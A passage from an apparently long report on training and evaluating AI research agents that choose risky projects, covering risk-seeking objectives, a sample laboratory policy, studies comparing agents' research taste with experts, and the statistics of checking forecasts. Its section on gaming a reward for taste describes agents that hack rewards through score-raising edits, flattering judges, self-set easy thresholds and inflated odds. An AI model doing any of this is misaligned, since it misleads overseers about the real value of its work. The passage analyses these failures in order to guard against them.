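Training on the mean score was hardly better than no training. But the entropic objective was nearly useless unless attempts could build on earlier solutions, so an appetite for risk is not enough by itself. The comparison covers one task, with one result per version, so luck may explain some of the smaller gaps.

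The method also needs graded scores, but many long shots either succeed or yield nothing. If every attempt scores 0, all three objectives weight every attempt equally, and the model learns nothing. According to *CURIO* (2026), a large β can also favour directions that score well now over those that score badly at first but might lead further. *CURIO* therefore adds a bonus for steps that are hard to predict. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) instead adds a bonus where several slightly different versions of the model disagree.

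No value of β is correct for every laboratory. *CurveRL* (2026) points out that the choice reflects the designer's attitude to risk. Best of *k* is easier to set, since *k* can be the number of attempts the laboratory will make. If payoffs are additive and the scores reflect their true size, the mean is already the right objective. A risk-seeking objective is useful when only the best result counts, or when the scale scores a breakthrough only slightly higher than routine work.

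### Ways to game a reward for taste

Whatever the objective, a model may learn to earn the reward without doing better research. For example, it may change the wording of its ideas but not the method. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes research agents that settle into a few kinds of code edit because those edits reliably raise the score, even when the system hasn't really improved. A laboratory that rewards variety should therefore compare the underlying methods. Papailiopoulos and colleagues did something similar by rewriting each solution as a standard description before comparing it with others.

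A model can also earn reward by tailoring its proposals to the judge's biases. *Debate as Reward* (2026) reports "numerous forms of reward hacking" in training a model to propose scientific ideas. The team rewrote the judge's instructions and replaced the single judge with several models that deliberate. The instructions in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) forbid plans that contain self-praise or claim results from experiments that never took place. Such rules can remove crude flattery, but they don't stop a model from favoring fashionable topics that the judge happens to score highly. A stronger safeguard would be to carry out a random sample of the winning ideas and use the outcomes to correct the judge.

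Agents can also succeed by setting themselves easy targets. In Kanke's study, each agent chose the threshold that its own experiment had to pass. That was harmless because the study didn't train the agents, but an agent rewarded for passing would learn to set the threshold low. Somebody else should set the threshold, or the reward should depend on the value of the result.

If a laboratory reserves money for long shots, an agent may present a safe project as risky, or a hopeless one as a long shot. Scoring its forecasts does little to prevent this. Under the squared-error score that Kanke used, which runs from 0 to 1, an agent that claims a 6% chance of success when the true chance is 2% does only 0.0016 points worse on average than if it had reported 2%. The estimate of a project's chance of success should come from a model or person with nothing to gain from the project's approval.

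### A sample policy

A laboratory could combine these methods in a short written policy. The figures here are only examples for a laboratory with 1,000 units of computing a month and long shots like those in the 100-unit budget.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Risk budget | Spend 30% of computing on projects with a 1% to 5% chance of success. People set the payoffs, and a separate model estimates the chances. A weighted draw decides which eligible projects start. |
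| Stopping rule | Give each project 2 units to answer the question on which its success most depends. If the answer is encouraging, give it 8 more. Until then, the agent may change its method but not its question. |
| Evidence required | Accept a success only after a proof check or a repeat by a fresh agent. Accept a failure only after a test that would probably have detected a success. |
| Record kept | Before work starts, write down the question, the estimated chance, the payoff and the test. Afterwards, add the result, the cost and the full log, without changing the first entry. |

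The early test follows ARPA-E's practice of ending weak projects, and the fixed question follows Station's commitments. The rule about failures is meant for agents that abandon ideas after weak tests, as those in the study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues did. The laboratory should also keep the decision to stop a project separate from the agent's training score.

Suppose 2% of these long shots would succeed if they ran to the end, and the early test keeps half of those and 20% of the failures. The monthly risk budget of 300 units is then enough for about 82 projects, and 44% of months produce no success. A director who reviewed the policy every month would soon be tempted to cancel it, so the laboratory should commit to it for at least a year.

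By then the record would contain nearly a thousand projects. If the 2% estimate is right, there should be about ten successes, and if the true rate is 1%, about five. Either rate could produce either number by chance, so the laboratory still couldn't be sure which was correct. But it would have much better evidence than a director who had watched ten long shots fail.

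## How agents' choices can be checked against human judgment

A laboratory that trains an agent to take risks has to check whether those risks are worth taking. Researchers have compared agents' choices with what experts prefer, what experts achieve on the same problem, and what happens when somebody carries out the chosen project. An expert can say within minutes which of two proposals looks better, but may be wrong. Results are better evidence, but long shots rarely succeed, so it takes many projects to judge an agent's choices this way.

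### Agreement with experienced researchers

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four of the ten scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then again after discussing them in pairs.

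Preferences based on the first scores agreed with other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work (23%) or how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty (21%), but in 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal. To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, after the discussion, had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

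The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. Almost all the other models did no better than guessing. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so even Fable 5's best result is only narrowly above chance.

Part of Fable 5's problem may be easy to fix. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

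Baig and colleagues also had five models rate which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more tractable. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated more novel and less tractable. The models' novelty ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but had little relation to the models' own preferences (−0.22 to 0.12). The models apparently recognised the novelty that researchers liked but gave it almost no weight. This suggests that an agent may turn down an ambitious project even when it can identify what is new about it.

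The test is less informative about proposals that are hard to judge, because the filter removed most of them. It would have excluded any long shot that left every researcher unsure. The team also ran a more realistic test in December 2025, entering two AI-written proposals, which people had picked from a batch of 40, in a real selection round for a research fellowship. They ranked 37th and last out of 74, and nobody noticed that AI had written them.

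### Choosing a direction or a question

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) uses the future work suggested in papers as a record of human choices. Each of its 80 pairs, drawn from 19 machine learning papers, matches a direction recommended by a paper's authors with a plausible one from a similar paper. Eight models saw each pair in both orders, so a model that guessed would pick the authors' direction both times in 25% of pairs. The models did so in 45% to 67.5% of pairs, and picked the other direction both times in 15% to 36%.

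Those disagreements may not be mistakes, since the authors' suggestion may not be the best next step. Ten people who tried 23 of the pairs picked the authors' direction in 61% of their choices. Gemini 3 Pro, the model that agreed with the authors most, picked it in about 76% of its individual choices, but that figure covers the full set of pairs.

A much simpler program that always picked the direction closest in meaning to the paper's goal and results would have matched the authors on 80% of pairs, more than any of the models did. A laboratory that trained its agents to agree with authors might therefore just teach them to stay close to existing work.

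In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had models choose their own questions, whereas authors' suggestions are next steps within a project. In their test, SnyderBench, 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. Graders, both doctoral candidates and AI models, compared these with condensed versions of highly cited papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which proposal would teach more about American politics.

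GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but designs from almost all the leading models released since January 2026 won more often than they lost. These models' questions still mostly lost to Snyder's. The design results are a little less impressive than they sound, because some of Snyder's papers are decades old and the models had read summaries of 22 of them as examples of good taste.

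The result on questions is harder to interpret because the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether question quality in political science is a meaningful target at all, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. The second idea can't easily explain the grades, since the graders didn't know who had asked each question. But if experts don't agree, a higher score for matching their judgments means little. The discussions in TASTE may help, because some disagreements disappear once both people understand the proposal.

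### Competing with experts on a fixed problem

When a problem has a clear score, researchers can compare an agent's results with an expert's without asking for anyone's opinion. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this for the choice of experiments, using eight AI research tasks such as choosing training data or improving an existing model. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code so that differences in programming skill wouldn't affect the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end processor.

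The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent and budget. The best expert attempt on each task became the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied between tasks. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

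This is good evidence that a model can choose experiments as well as a capable specialist, at least on tasks like these. It doesn't show how well a model chooses problems, because every task came with one. A late breakthrough also adds little to measured efficiency, because further improvement doesn't count once a model has passed the expert's final score. Jaffe and Sherburn report final scores separately. These have doubled about every 15 months, while efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

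An AI classifier classified none of 540 of the models' final submissions as invented, as opposed to tuned, combined or modified from earlier work. It also found no inventions in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. But the experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks may not have called for any. A person with 40 hours of computing and a score to raise has good reason to start with known methods.

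Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks to test how agents perform without a clear score. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant with only four tasks, and no expert attempted the tasks with the scoring method hidden. But the drops fit other evidence that agents have more trouble when success is hard to measure.

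Experts were also better at recognising when a result was due to luck. The strongest experts first measured how much a score changed when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment, which would be a problem in a portfolio of long shots, where most apparent successes may be flukes.

### How ratings changed once researchers carried out the ideas

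Outside such tasks, people usually judge an idea before anyone has tried it. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 experts in language processing, who wrote one each, with ideas from an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers, who didn't know the source, rated the AI ideas more novel, by 5.64 to 4.84 on a ten-point scale. When the reviewers were split into two groups, the groups agreed only 56% of the time on which ideas belonged near the top and which near the bottom, compared with 50% for guessing.

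The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting (0.85) and how novel (0.73) they found an idea, but barely with its feasibility (0.10). This is the opposite of the penalty for novelty in the medical school's grant competition. The novelty here was mostly in ways of prompting a language model, so a failed idea would have wasted little money.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one of the ideas to carry out. AI had generated 24 of these ideas and people had written the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the work and wrote short papers, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the ideas had come from.

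| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores on each, but with so few ideas, those final differences were not statistically significant.

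The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores fell. Before the work, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed, and afterwards they could see whether it had. They also noticed weak comparisons and high computing requirements that nobody had mentioned before. Changes to the plans explain little of the fall. In six AI projects, researchers used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned human one, but leaving those projects out didn't change the conclusions.

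Chance may explain some of the fall in the AI ideas' scores. The 24 AI ideas had an average score of 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the earlier study. A group that starts with unusually high scores will tend to score lower the second time, even if nothing is wrong with the ideas. But starting from 5.5, the fall would still have been about 1.4 points, and the human ideas' scores hardly fell.

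Most scores given before the work correlated only weakly with those given after it. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. A laboratory that funded the AI proposals rated most exciting might therefore have done worse than one that chose at random, although 24 ideas are too few to be sure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also long out of date, and newer models may produce better ideas.

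Testing ideas has become much easier since then. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, software wrote and ran the code for hundreds of ideas. But the outcome depended on which model wrote the code. On one task, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas produced a valid result when it wrote the code itself, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote it. A laboratory that compares ideas by their outcomes therefore needs to use the same agent to implement them all, and to separate failures of the code from failures of the idea.

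### Running the experiments that agents ranked last

In *rTaste*, Kanke tried to run every experiment the agents proposed, including those they considered least worth running. Six models each worked from seven recent papers, handling each paper once alone and once as a team of copies. Each time, the model proposed five small experiments, forecast whether each would pass a threshold, and ranked them. Another agent then attempted each experiment without knowing who had proposed it or how it ranked. The agents completed 412 of the 415 experiments, and three AI models judged the results.

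Only 5% of the experiments opened a new direction, and 44% of the proposals appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written after reading only the paper. For one paper, the four larger models all put the same check first, whether they worked alone or in a team.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. Their sound experiments passed the threshold 25% of the time, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The two OpenAI models may have failed more often because they took more risks, but these figures alone don't establish that.

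But each agent set its own thresholds, and the OpenAI models set stricter ones. Suppose an experiment finds an improvement of 6 points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 10, and the threshold is 3. The experiment passes if the agent compares the 6 with the threshold, but fails if the agent uses the lower end of the interval, 2. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol compared an end of the interval in 122 of their 140 proposals, while the two Claude models did so in 5 of 135. Across all models, 22% of sound experiments with this stricter test passed, compared with 45% of those with a plain threshold. Since nearly all the strict tests came from the two OpenAI models, it's unclear from the data how much of the gap comes from bolder ideas and how much from stricter tests.

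For one paper, four sets of proposals included the same hypothesis, and the AI reviewers read all four results as supporting it. The hypothesis passed in the three sets with a threshold of 5 points and failed in the fourth, where the threshold was 8.

The evidence that agents' rankings help is weak. An agent's top-ranked experiment was also the AI judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent wrote down first did about as well. The top-ranked experiment's estimated advantage was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. The top-ranked experiment was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

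The agents also favoured safe experiments. Their first choices passed 47% of the time and their last choices 29%. The judges had seen the results and tended to rank passing experiments higher, so some of the 38% may reflect that agents and judges both like clear positive results. But the agents knew that every experiment would run regardless of rank, and they might rank more carefully if they had to give up one project to fund another.

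### A check for worthwhile risk

None of these tests measures how well an agent divides a budget between projects with different odds and payoffs. Kanke suggests a step toward such a test, in which agents and human researchers would each get a fixed budget to spend on their own proposals. A laboratory could extend this design into a fuller test.

Checking an agent's choices against human judgment would begin with a written record. For each proposed project, the agent estimates the chance of success, using a definition of success that someone else wrote. A few experts then rate how valuable a success would be. They should do this before the work starts, because people and models both rate an idea differently once they know how it turned out. They should also discuss their scores, as the researchers in TASTE did.

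The agent then chooses which projects to fund, and human experts choose from the same list with the same budget. The laboratory runs the projects in both selections, along with a random sample of those that neither chose. One coding agent carries out all the projects without being told who chose which. The laboratory can compare the value each selection produced per unit of budget.

The random sample matters because success among the chosen projects doesn't show that the agent chose well. Suppose an agent funds 100 of 1,000 proposals and 5 of those succeed. If the rejected projects would also have succeeded 5% of the time, with similar payoffs and costs, the laboratory would have done about as well choosing at random. Comparing success rates alone could also be misleading, because an agent that rejected every long shot would probably have a higher success rate than the random sample, even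 if the projects it rejected held most of the value.

The laboratory also needs to check the forecasts separately for each level of risk. An agent is *calibrated* if projects to which it gives a 20% chance succeed about 20% of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities. An agent can have a good overall record and still be seriously wrong about long shots, as in these invented figures.

| Forecast chance of success | Projects | Successes forecast | Actual successes |
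|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 138 |
| 25% | 200 | 50 | 46 |
| 4% | 200 | 8 | 2 |
| All | 600 | 198 | 186 |

Overall, the agent forecast only 6% more successes than occurred. But it forecast four times as many successful long shots as occurred, an error large enough to make a long shot seem worth trying when it isn't.

A single accuracy score can also mislead, because some sets of experiments are easier to forecast than others. In Kanke's study, GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was 0.120 and Claude Fable 5.1's was 0.222, where lower is better. GPT-6 Astra had an easier job, so these scores don't show that it was almost twice as good at forecasting. Only 20% of its experiments passed, so giving every experiment a 20% chance of passing would have scored 0.16. Claude Fable 5.1's passed 55% of the time, and always forecasting 55% would have scored about 0.25. Both agents did better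 than these simple forecasts.

### How many long shots the check needs

Suppose an agent says its long shots have a 2% chance of success, and the laboratory suspects the true figure is 1%. With the budget of 100 units, long shots are better than incremental projects at 2% but not at 1%. The laboratory can run *n* long shots, count the successes and accept the 2% figure if the count reaches some cutoff. At a success rate of *p*, the count has a mean of *np* and a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)).

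With 1,570 projects, the laboratory should expect about 31 successes if its success rate is 2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5, and about 16 if the rate is 1%, with a standard deviation of 3.9. Using a cutoff of 23, it would pick the wrong rate no more than 5% of the time, whichever rate is true. With fewer projects, the two ranges overlap too much to keep the error rate that low. If the laboratory can accept a 10% chance of error, it needs about 950 projects, and for 20%, about 450.

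| Success rates to tell apart | Projects needed, with at most a 5% chance of error |
|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 200 |
| 20% and 10% | 135 |
| 6% and 2% | 260 |
| 2% and 1% | 1,570 |

A laboratory needs a few hundred projects to catch an agent that inflates its odds from 2% to 6%. Catching one that inflates them from 1% to 2% takes six times as many, or 1,570. At 10 units each, that many long shots would use 157 times the budget of 100 units.

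The laboratory can cut this by about half on average by updating its opinion after every project instead of waiting for a fixed number. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 2%, and it takes about 68 failures to cancel one success. If the laboratory starts undecided and stops once the odds reach 19 to 1 either way, it will usually need 700 to 900 projects, though an unlucky run could take much longer.

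Forecasting in stages also saves money. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of showing that its central assumption is right, and then a 10% chance of success, or 2% overall. If the first stage costs 2 units, the laboratory can tell a 20% chance from a 10% chance with 135 projects, for 270 units. Telling 10% from 5% in the second stage takes about 300 projects that have passed the first, so the laboratory would still have to start about 1,500. But most of them would end after the first stage, so the total would be about 5,400 units instead of 15,700, assuming the early test never stops a project that would have succeeded.

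If the test does stop good projects, the check takes longer. The sample policy for a laboratory with 1,000 units a month starts about 82 long shots a month and keeps only half of those that would succeed. The laboratory would then have to distinguish a 1% success rate from a 0.5% one, which takes about 3,140 projects, or a little over three years. By then it would probably have replaced its agents several times, so the record would mix results from old and new models.

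These figures also assume that the projects succeed or fail independently. If the projects come in groups of ten that share an assumption, even a correlation of 0.1 within each group would nearly double the number needed, to about 3,000. Copies of one model tend to choose similar projects, so a laboratory should not treat a thousand of their attempts as independent evidence.

Comparing chosen projects with rejected ones is harder still, because the laboratory knows neither success rate in advance. It would need about 3,200 of each to show that chosen long shots succeed 2% of the time and rejected ones 1%. If the rates were 20% and 10%, about 270 of each would be enough. A laboratory could therefore test an agent's choices on moderately risky projects, but it would then have to assume that the agent's judgment is as good for projects with much worse odds. Kanke's experiments can't support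 that assumption, because most of them had far better odds than 2%.

Mathematics is the best place to test an agent's forecasts directly. OpenAI's October run covered about 4,000 open problems. At $100 to $1,000 each, 1,570 attempts would cost $157,000 to $1.6 million. A company already planning such a run could have its agent forecast the result for every problem first, at very little extra cost. The forecasts would be useful for long shots only if enough problems had about a 2% chance of being solved, and accuracy in mathematics might not carry over to medicine or physics.

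A laboratory that can run only fifty long shots can't check its agents this way on its own. If each long shot had a 2% chance of success, the laboratory would have a 36% chance of seeing no successes, and if each had a 1% chance, a 61% chance. It could pool its records with other laboratories, but only if they all wrote down their forecasts beforehand, used the same definition of success and shared their failures.
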